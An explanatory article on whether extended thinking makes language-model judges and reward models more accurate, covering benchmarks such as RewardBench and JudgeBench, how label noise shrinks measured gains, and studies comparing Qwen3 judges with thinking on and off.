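# Whether extended thinking makes language-model judges and reward models more accurate

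## How language models judge, and how their accuracy is measured

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another model's output. Human evaluation is slow and costly at scale, and judges have taken over much of it. They rank competing models in benchmarks, choose the best of several candidate answers, and supply the reward when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. A reward model scores another model's outputs, either to train that model or to select among the outputs. The model being trained is called the policy. Judges and reward models began as separate lines of work, but *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes them as converging, since a judge's preferences can also serve as a reward.

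Developers have trained many recent language models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This is called extended thinking, or thinking for short. In chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, a user asks a model to reason step by step, whether or not it was trained to. Both use more test-time compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. Thinking has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but a model that solves problems well does not necessarily judge answers well. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open models usually teach them to reason on problems with verifiable answers and do not train them explicitly to judge.

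### One comparison, judged twice

Zhang and colleagues used the Qwen3 models, an open family whose thinking can be switched on or off, to judge the same pairs of answers. They prompted the judge to compare two assistants' answers for accuracy, helpfulness, depth and similar qualities, ignore their order and length, and end with the letter of the better one. Even with thinking off, the judge wrote a short explanation before giving the letter.

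The answer to one mathematics item depended on how many times the prime number 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With thinking off, the judge relied on how the two answers looked. It noted that both assistants gave step-by-step solutions, found assistant B's explanations more detailed and convincing, and picked B. But B had miscounted the contribution of 49, which counts twice because it is 7 × 7. With thinking on, the judge did the calculation itself. It counted seven multiples of 7 up to 50 and one multiple of 49, which gives 7 + 1 = 8, saw that B had undercounted, and correctly picked A.

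### Types of judge and types of task

A scalar reward model outputs one number for a response and writes no reasoning. Developers usually make one by replacing the last layers of a language model with a layer that yields a single score, then training it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability that A is the better response:

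P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such scores barely distinguish a true answer from a false one. A correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. Under the formula above, these scores imply roughly even odds between the first two sentences and a 54% preference for the long false one over the true one.

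A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, with or without reasoning first, and a program extracts the choice or score from it. Some hybrids write a critique and also output a separate number. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls generative reward models that spend extra test-time compute on reasoning before they score "reasoning reward models". *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can run a generative reward model several times on the same response, get different critiques, and add up their scores, while rerunning a scalar reward model gains nothing because it returns the same number every time.

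In pairwise judging, the model chooses the better of two responses, as in the factorial example. In pointwise judging, it scores one response alone, say from 1 to 10. Pointwise scoring is more flexible because it works for any number of responses, while a pairwise judge needs an additional method to rank more than two. Pairwise verdicts are easier to test, and most of the benchmarks below consist of pairs. Scalar reward models are pointwise by design, so a pairwise test has them score each response separately and then compares the scores.

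Tasks also differ in whether their answers can be checked. A task is checkable if calculation, proof, running code or a reference answer can show whether an answer is right, as with a sum, a program with tests or a multiple-choice question. A task is open-ended if it has no single right answer and people judge the quality, as with a poem or advice to a friend. Many requests mix the two, and a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output, can make parts of an open-ended answer checkable.

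### The benchmarks and their labels

Each item in a benchmark for judges contains responses and a label that marks the better one. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's choice matches the label, so its meaning depends on who or what produced the labels.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test set for reward models, with 2,985 prompts in four categories. Each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

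- Chat (358 prompts) covers ordinary requests. Most pairs set a strong model against a weak one, for instance GPT-4 Turbo against the far smaller Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456) holds trick questions and near misses. Many of the rejected responses read well but answer a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740) favours refusals of dangerous or offensive requests, and favours real answers to harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
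- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions in mathematics with wrong ones from a model.

Test pairs are easy to make by matching a strong model's response with a weak model's, but a reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses in most of the set. For chat, they had it insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. For code and mathematics, they used unit tests and known answers to identify the right and wrong responses. They then rewrote every response in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one. On the pairs where the wrong answer had the more attractive style, a leading reward model scored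 46.6%, worse than guessing.

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench in a similar way. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each of a set of difficult questions, kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the item counts as wrong if its two verdicts contradict each other. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, so a JudgeBench result under this rule is not comparable with one from a single pass. Some studies report on 620 pairs because they include a further 270 with answers from Claude 3 models, as *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) describes.

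*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers four responses to each of 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones from real users. In most of the benchmark, only one of the four is right, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Its six domains get their labels in different ways. Small programs check whether a response obeyed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and people verified every item in mathematics. In the factuality domain, a response counts as accurate when two language models independently label it accurate. People only spot-checked these labels, so a thinking judge that caught an error both models had missed would be marked wrong.

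Two other benchmarks directly target human preference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE. One part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' replies to their own prompts. The other contains 2,555 prompts from established tests in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, each with 32 automatically checked responses. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contains over 18,000 pairs of responses across 49 everyday scenarios, although GPT-4 labelled them, by scoring every response on a five-point scale.

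| Benchmark | Source of the label | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | Reference solutions and known bugs | Correctness |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | Mostly a deliberate mismatch with the instruction; ratings for 37 items | Mostly correctness |
| RewardBench, Safety | The makers' rule on when to refuse | A policy on refusals |
| RewardBench, Chat | Strong against weak model, or ratings far apart, with a human check | Preference |
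| RewardBench 2 | Programs, people and other language models, depending on the domain | Correctness, with a refusal policy in Safety |
| JudgeBench | Answer keys and code tests | Correctness |
| RM-Bench | Inserted errors, answer keys and code tests | Correctness, with a refusal policy in Safety |
| PPE Correctness | Answer keys and automatic checks | Correctness |
| PPE Preference | Votes by individual users | Preference |
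| RMB | Scores from GPT-4 | Preference, as GPT-4 estimates it |

Studies that compare judges with human graders often report measures other than accuracy, because two graders who each give most items the same mark will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, and also works with missing ratings and ordered scales. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. The corrections can be large. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) reports one comparison of model and human grades with 70.8% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.572. In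 *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118.

### What thinking can add to a verdict

Extended thinking gives a judge more computation but no new information. Its reasoning can draw only on the prompt and on what the model learned in training.

A judge can settle many questions by working through the text, such as whether a reply obeys a word limit, whether one step of a proof follows from the step before, or what a function returns for an empty list. A judge that answers at once has to go by appearances. JudgeBench rests on a related premise, that a model which cannot reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell right solutions from wrong ones. If thinking lets the judge solve the problem, it should also help with the grading. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found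 that thinking produced the largest gains, for the least extra computation, in mathematics and coding.

Facts are different, because the judge may have to know them already. For example, it can't learn from the two short replies about Schrödinger's cat that the thought experiment concerns superposition. A judge that knows the relevant fact may not need a chain of thought. In an RM-Bench item that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, one reply attributes the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge picked the right one with thinking both off and on.

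A judge with a false belief can reason its way to a wrong verdict. Another case from Zhang and colleagues is a JudgeBench question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The thinking judge decided that the answer was option (I), a 128 Hz tuning fork, faulted assistant B for settling on option (D), and chose A, although B was labelled the better response. With thinking off, the same model picked B, but largely because B's answer was more detailed, which is a poor reason. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning chains that widen the evaluation and bring in irrelevant considerations, but a mistaken belief about medicine seems to explain this excerpt at least as well. A chain may help a model recall or cross-check something it half knows, but it cannot produce a fact that the model never learned.

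Extended thinking also cannot give a judge the raters' taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that some share p of the whole population prefers response A, and that the preference label is the choice of one random member of that population. If p is 0.6, a judge that knows the population perfectly will always pick A and will match the recorded vote 60% of the time. Thinking about the two responses cannot reveal which rater voted. It might still help a judge work out what most people would like, because training has exposed the judge to a lot of human opinion. How much it helps is an empirical question, and the labels themselves make it hard to answer.

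### How wrong labels shrink a measured gain

Suppose a judge is right on a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, regardless of whether the judge is right. The judge matches the label in two situations: both are right, or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured gain in a judge's accuracy is the real gain multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.25 the factor is one half, so a judge that improves from 80% to 90% appears to improve from 65% to 70%, and a perfect judge would score only 75%. Halving the gain also means a study needs roughly four times as many items to distinguish it from chance. On 350 pairs, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A small measured gain on open-ended tasks is therefore weak evidence that the real gain is small.

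A label error rate of 0.25 is realistic, though perhaps somewhat high for the better sets. Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 200 sampled pairs, and their choices matched the RMB labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. For RewardBench's labels, the match was 74.8% for helpfulness, 72.4% for Chat Hard and 89.1% for harmlessness. If the annotators were always right, about a quarter of the helpfulness labels would be wrong, but some of the disagreement comes from the annotators' own mistakes. *TripScore* (2025) corrects for this in judgments of travel plans with three possible verdicts, where raters who agreed 71.7% of the time were each estimated to be about 83.9% reliable. With two verdicts, and assuming labels and annotators are equally reliable, the same reasoning gives an error rate of about 14% for 75.4% agreement. At that rate, a true ten-point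 gain would be measured as seven points.

Other sets are noisier. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree. That corresponds to an e of 0.3 to 0.4 in the formula, so a real gain of ten points would show up as only two to four. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in some public preference datasets approach 50%, where differences between judges would be undetectable.

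The formula assumes that errors fall at random, and they probably do not. The same study notes that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard questions crowd workers short of time favour the longer or more plausible answer, a weakness that many judges share. If a quarter of the labels wrongly favoured the longer response, a judge that chose the longer response on those pairs and got 90% of the others right would score 92.5%, although its true accuracy would be 67.5%. A judge that was right 90% of the time on both groups of pairs would score 70%. The case is extreme, but *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only uniform, symmetric noise guarantees that the model with the best score on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. If thinking makes a judge less susceptible to length and polish, its score on a preference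 benchmark could fall even though its true accuracy rose.

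## Early experiments with chain-of-thought prompting for judges

By 2023, asking a language model to reason step by step was a standard way to get better answers to mathematics and logic problems. Two papers from that year applied the idea to judging, and both reported that it helped. But they used different forms of step-by-step reasoning, and neither compared a judge that reasoned about the responses with one that gave only a verdict. Researchers soon made that comparison and got mixed results. A detailed study from March 2025 found that having judges write a short explanation before the score often made them less accurate.

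### G-Eval's evaluation steps

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter et al., 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score summaries and chatbot replies for qualities such as coherence and fluency. The prompt described the task, defined the quality and ended with the words "Evaluation Steps:", which the model completed with a numbered list. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main points, check that the summary presented them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers added this list to the scoring prompt and asked for only a number. G-Eval's "chain of thought" is closer to a rubric than to reasoning, because the judge wrote nothing about a particular summary before scoring it.

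The main test used SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had rated for four qualities. Liu and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the human raters put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation averaged 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. When the prompt only asked for a score from 1 to 5, with no steps or definitions, the average was 0.479, so the steps added less than the description of the task and criteria did.

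Later studies did not consistently reproduce even this small gain. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) added the same kind of steps to a different set of scoring prompts, and the average on SummEval was 0.523 both with and without them. The paper argues that judging text quality, unlike mathematics, is not a strict chain of reasoning, so the steps only restate the criteria. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) repeated the test with ChatGPT, then a version of GPT-3.5. The steps improved its ratings of coherence, consistency and relevance on SummEval but worsened its ratings of fluency. On Topical-Chat, a set of rated chatbot replies, they made no significant difference to three qualities and lowered agreement with people on the fourth.

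Chiang and Lee also tested whether having the judge discuss the text itself helps. They left out the evaluation steps and compared four ways of asking for a rating. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset.

| What the prompt asked for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
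| A rating, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Asking for an analysis first gave the best averages, but much of the improvement did not come from reasoning. In the second row, ChatGPT mostly replied with a single number, as it did in the first, but its ratings were closer to people's. In the third row, ChatGPT gave its rating before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation could not have influenced the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation steers the model towards ratings that are easy to justify, and that these tend to be the ones people give.

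Analysing first did seem to help ChatGPT rate groundedness, which is whether a chatbot's reply uses the facts supplied to it. The correlation was 0.58 when ChatGPT rated first and 0.73 when it analysed first. A judge can check groundedness against the text, so reasoning should help most here. Across all the qualities, however, Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between the two orders. Their results are a reason for caution about any study that compares a prompt asking for reasoning with one asking only for a number, because the wording can change the ratings even if the reasoning has no effect.

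### Solving the problem before grading it

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish language models as judges. MT-Bench contains 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes on models' answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with one another 81%.

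The standard MT-Bench prompt already asked the judge to compare the answers and write a short explanation before its verdict. GPT-4 still misgraded math problems that it could solve. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. Assistant A answered $115 and assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, then wrote that they added to $295 and declared B correct. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it answered $280.

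Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 the answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. They counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct.

- With the standard prompt, it failed 14 times.
- With a chain-of-thought prompt that told it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, it failed 6 times.
- With a reference answer in the prompt, it failed 3 times. GPT-4 had written this reference itself, in a separate run in which it did not see the assistants' answers.

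The judge model generated the reference answer itself without seeing the candidate answers, so the reference added no outside information. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the judge saw both candidate answers while solving the problem, and Zheng and colleagues found that it often repeated the exact mistake in one of them. A model with extended thinking also reads the candidate answers before it reasons, so it could copy their mistakes too.

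Ten questions are too few to show whether the difference between 6 failures and 3 is real. The drop from 14 is more convincing, although the count leaves out correct answers that the judge may have rejected. A reference answer can also be wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025), a study of reference answers, points out that MT-Bench's references were unfiltered output from a language model. If a reference contains an error, the prompt gives the judge that error as the standard for grading.

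### Reading a judge's score from its probabilities

A language model does not settle on a single score internally. Before it writes the score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, including each number on the scale. Most users see only the number that the model prints, which is usually the most likely one. With access to the probabilities, they can calculate the mean score instead, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results:

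mean score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose a judge gives response A a score of 3 with probability 0.40 and 4 with probability 0.60, and gives response B the same scores with probabilities 0.48 and 0.52. The most likely score is 4 for both responses, which is a tie, but the means are 3.60 for A and 3.52 for B, which slightly favors A. If the judge first writes an explanation that describes each response as good but not outstanding, it might then give both a score of 4 with probability 0.99. Both means would be 3.99, and the slight preference for A would disappear.

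G-Eval already used the mean of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated the scores, and that whole-number scores produced many ties. Using the mean raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation on SummEval from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 sampled ratings, and GPT-4's correlation rose from 0.502 to 0.514.

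### The judgment-distribution study

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the mean and the most likely score with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They used four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small open model trained specifically for evaluation. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one requesting a short explanation before the judgment and one requesting the judgment alone. They tested the judges on RewardBench and on the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all human voters agreed. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

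The judges evaluated responses in three ways. In pointwise scoring, they rated each response on its own from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, they rated both responses in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking, they only picked the better one. For the two pairwise methods, Wang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, first with an explanation and then without.

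| Judge | Pointwise, most likely score | Pointwise, mean score | Pairwise ranking, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 | 69.7 / 48.8 |

The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

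Most of this average comes from the three small models. The explanation had small, mixed effects on GPT-4o. In pointwise scoring, it lowered performance by 0.6 points on RewardBench and raised it by 0.4 on MT-Bench. In pairwise ranking, it lowered performance by 1.9 points on RewardBench and raised it by 1.4 on MT-Bench.

For the small models, the effect depended on the type of judgment. On RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, an explanation lowered Llama's pointwise accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% but raised its pairwise ranking accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses at once is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the loss of information it causes. Prometheus gives weaker support for this because, without an explanation, it scored 33.4% in pairwise ranking on MT-Bench, far below chance, which suggests that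 the model mishandled the prompt.

The effect of explanations also depended on the scoring scale. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's mean scores were more accurate with an explanation than without (87.4% vs. 86.7% on RewardBench and 84.8% vs. 82.9% on MT-Bench). Llama was still more accurate without one on both benchmarks. The finding that explanations hurt pointwise judging is fairly solid for small models, but for GPT-4o it depends on details of the set-up.

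### Where the information goes

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses in pointwise scoring to "sharpening", in which a judge writes out one line of reasoning and its probabilities then concentrate around the score that reasoning supports. They measured this by the standard deviation of the judge's scores. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, the standard deviation was about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. It also fell in every other setting they measured for GPT-4o and Llama.

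Their analysis of ties shows that the lost spread contained useful information. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean scores picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so using the mean should add about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. With an explanation, 13% of pairs tied and the mean scores picked the better response in only 64% of those, so the same calculation gives 1.8 points. Llama's ties also fell with an explanation, from 35% to 27% of pairs, and the mean scores' accuracy on them fell from 69% to 60%.

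This differs slightly from the invented example because explanations did not produce more ties overall. They settled some close cases and left less information to average in the others.

Wang and colleagues tried several other ways to turn the probabilities into a preference, including the median, a rounded mean and a "risk-averse" mean that lowers a response's score if the judge assigns much probability to low ratings. When GPT-4o judged RewardBench responses without writing an explanation, the risk-averse mean reached 88.4% accuracy, against 88.0% for the ordinary mean. Methods that allowed fractional scores generally beat those that returned whole numbers, again because they produced fewer ties.

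An explanation can also make a judge both more accurate and more overconfident. In pairwise ranking on MT-Bench, explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy in picking the response people preferred from 85.9% to 87.3%. But the mean squared error between the strength of the judge's preference and the average human vote rose from 0.101 to 0.136. The judge expressed too much certainty on pairs where people disagreed.

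Intermediate steps also made GPT-4o less accurate at ranking longer lists of responses. Its accuracy was 69.9% on RM-Bench and 86.8% on MT-Bench when it ranked the responses directly, but 62.4% and 83.7% when it first compared every pair. These comparisons were single letters with no written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

### What carries over to models trained to think

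None of the four judges had been trained in extended thinking, and their explanations were brief, so Wang and colleagues' results can't show what happens when a model works through a long calculation, notices a mistake and corrects it. They also tried only one wording of the request for each type of judgment, took a single explanation for each judgment, and did not test whether averaging over many explanations would help.

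Thinking probably does narrow the spread of a judge's probabilities over possible verdicts. Once a long chain of thought has found an error in response B, the verdict is nearly certain. But this narrowing does harm only if the discarded information was more useful than what the reasoning found. A miscount found in a mathematics answer is better evidence than the vague preference it replaces. When the judge compares two competent poems, there may be no error to find, and the vague preference may be the best evidence it has.

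Part of the loss may come from using only one chain. If a judge can write many different chains c about the same response, the overall probability of a score s is

P(s) = Σ P(c) × P(s given c)

and the variance of the score has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a chain + variance between the chains' mean scores

A single chain of thought can hide a judge's uncertainty about a score. If one chain ends in a confident 4 and another in a confident 3, each looks certain on its own, but the disagreement shows that the case is close. Sampling several chains and averaging their scores captures this uncertainty but takes more compute. The average may differ from the score the model would have given without reasoning, because the reasoning may have changed its judgment.

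To find out how much of the 2025 result applies to thinking models, researchers would need to run the same model on the same pairs with thinking off, with a short explanation, and with thinking on. For each setting, they would record the most likely score, the mean score, and the average over several chains. They would report near ties separately from clear cases, and checkable tasks separately from open-ended ones. If averaging over several chains made the thinking judge as accurate on near ties as the non-thinking judge's mean score, the problem would be relying on one chain. If the thinking judge were still less accurate, the reasoning itself would be making its initial judgment worse.

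The scoring method also affects how to interpret direct comparisons of thinking and non-thinking judges, such as the one by Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) with small Qwen3 models. A comparison that uses only the printed verdict can put the non-thinking judge at a disadvantage, because that judge can gain more from using the mean of its score distribution. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o's pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the explanation appeared to help by 1.1 points with the most likely score and to hurt by 0.6 points with the mean.

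## The same model judging with thinking on and off

The experiments with short explanations could not show how a long chain of thought affects a judge. Comparing a thinking model with a different, non-thinking model can't isolate the effect either, because the two may also differ in size, training and knowledge. The Qwen3 models avoid this problem because switching their thinking on or off does not change their weights, the numbers learned in training. If one of these models judges the same pairs in both modes, a difference in accuracy should come from what it writes before the verdict.

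Zhang and colleagues found that switching thinking on in Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9%, a gain of 5.7 points. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a model that DeepSeek made by training the same Llama base on long chains of reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.3% and DeepSeek's model scored 79.9%, a gain of 12.6 points. Some of that larger gain probably comes from DeepSeek's extra training rather than from thinking itself, and Llama also had more room to improve than Qwen.

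Because the judges still explain themselves briefly with thinking off, such comparisons mostly measure what long thinking adds to a short explanation.

### Small judges on RewardBench

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B). The judges saw every RewardBench pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with thinking off and then on.

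| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.97 / 83.03 | 44.52 / 46.60 | 47.77 / 48.11 | 51.53 / 70.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.45 / 93.02 | 46.60 / 60.14 | 71.59 / 71.69 | 65.79 / 86.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.11 / 96.09 | 60.09 / 78.78 | 84.19 / 87.70 | 77.06 / 96.08 |

Thinking added about 10 points at every model size, averaged over the four categories, but which categories gained most depended on the size. The 0.6B judge gained 19 points in both Chat and Reasoning and almost nothing in the other two. The 4B judge already scored near the maximum in Chat without thinking, and gained 19 points in both Chat Hard and Reasoning. Those two categories consist largely of near misses, bugs and wrong steps, which a judge can find by working through the text.

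Jayarao and colleagues describe the 0.6B judge as worse than random on Chat Hard and Safety, and reasonably conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of capability. But "worse than random" may overstate the result. With thinking on, 7% of the model's Chat Hard outputs contained no verdict in the required format. If those outputs counted as errors, a judge that guessed on all the others would score 46.5%, nearly identical to the model's score. Formatting can't explain the results for the 4B judge, which left out the verdict less than 1% of the time in either mode.

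The pattern also holds outside English. On a sample from M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages, thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy improved in every language, with the smallest gain in Simplified Chinese (4.8 points) and the largest in Persian (13.1 points). Accuracy on Chat again barely changed (94.0% and 93.9%), while accuracy on Reasoning rose from 73.3% to 93.6%.

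### Giving the judge more information instead

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the non-thinking models in other ways. They gave them three, five or seven example pairs with the correct verdicts, a reference answer from Anthropic's much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric. They also combined several verdicts on the same pair. The table shows the 4B judge's accuracy, averaged over the four categories, and its computation relative to the plain non-thinking judge.

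| Set-up | Average accuracy | Safety accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, plain prompt | 79.1 | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| Off, several verdicts combined | 80.0 | 84.5 | 3.0 |
| Off, seven examples | 83.6 | 91.7 | 8.2 |
| Off, rubric | 84.0 | 95.3 | 1.3 |
| Off, reference answer | 85.3 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Thinking on, plain prompt | 89.7 | 87.7 | 1.8 |

Combining verdicts tripled the computation but gained less than a point, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of thinking. In Reasoning, the 4B judge scored 96.1% with thinking and 85.7% with a reference answer, which is more surprising because a reference adds knowledge from a stronger model and thinking adds none. One likely cause is that most of this category is code, and two correct programs can look quite different. Even with a correct program for comparison, a judge still has to trace what each program being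 judged does. The smallest judge could not make use of references, and its accuracy in Chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1% when it was given them.

Safety is the exception. At 4B, examples, references and rubrics all beat thinking, the rubric by 7.6 points. The 1.7B model scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics are better for safety across model sizes, but at 0.6B the rubric lowered accuracy from 47.8% with the plain prompt to 44.0%, while thinking gave 48.1%. That model did best with seven examples, at 58.0%.

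They attribute the advantage of rubrics to the task, since safety judgments depend on a policy. This fits how Lambert and colleagues labelled the Safety pairs, using a rule on when a model should refuse. A judge may not work out someone else's rule even if it thinks about a request for a long time, but a rubric can include that rule.

The size of the rubric's lead is harder to interpret, because the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench. They stated in the rubric for dangerous requests that the correct behaviour is to refuse, and in the one for harmless requests with alarming words that the prompts are safe. Much of the difficulty in judging these requests is telling the two kinds apart, and with these rubrics the judge doesn't have to. A developer who grades unsorted requests would need a single rubric for all of them, which would probably help less. Jayarao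 and colleagues report results with thinking on only for the plain prompt, so they also don't show whether a judge with both a rubric and thinking would do better still.

### Which verdicts change

In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang and colleagues covered more benchmarks and a larger model. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B on RewardBench, on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, and on RewardBench 2, which they used in pairs so that guessing scores 50%. They used the same sampling settings and nearly the same prompt with thinking on and off. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B judge, and by 5.7 points for the 8B judge.

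Thinking made the judge more accurate on mathematics and coding in all three benchmarks. On safety and knowledge, it improved accuracy little and in some cases reduced it. A benchmark's overall gain therefore depends heavily on its mix of tasks. Mathematics and code make up 48% of RewardBench but only 26% of JudgeBench, where half of the pairs test knowledge.

The weak result for knowledge matters because these questions have definite answers. They are college-level multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, including physics, chemistry and law, and some have as many as ten options. They are easy to grade with an answer key, but the judge doesn't have one. Thinking seems to help when the judge can work out the answer from the material it is given, and not every question with a checkable answer meets that condition.

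Zhang and colleagues sort cases into three kinds. Thinking helps when the judge has to verify something (the factorial item), is redundant when the right choice is apparent (the colour of Mars), and misleads the judge when it brings in irrelevant considerations (the vibration test).

Jayarao and colleagues counted how often the 4B judge's two modes led to different results, which gives a rough idea of how common each kind is. The table shows percentages of all judgments. "Same result" means that both modes were right or both were wrong.

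| Category | Same result | Right only with thinking on | Right only with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Chat Hard | 73.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Safety | 91.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 81.7 | 16.6 | 1.7 |

Thinking left most verdicts unchanged. It corrected far more than it spoiled in Chat Hard and Reasoning, and roughly two for every one it spoiled in Safety. In Chat, it corrected about 19 of 716 verdicts and spoiled about 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the changes in every category would have happened anyway, because a judge that samples its words at random does not always give the same verdict twice.

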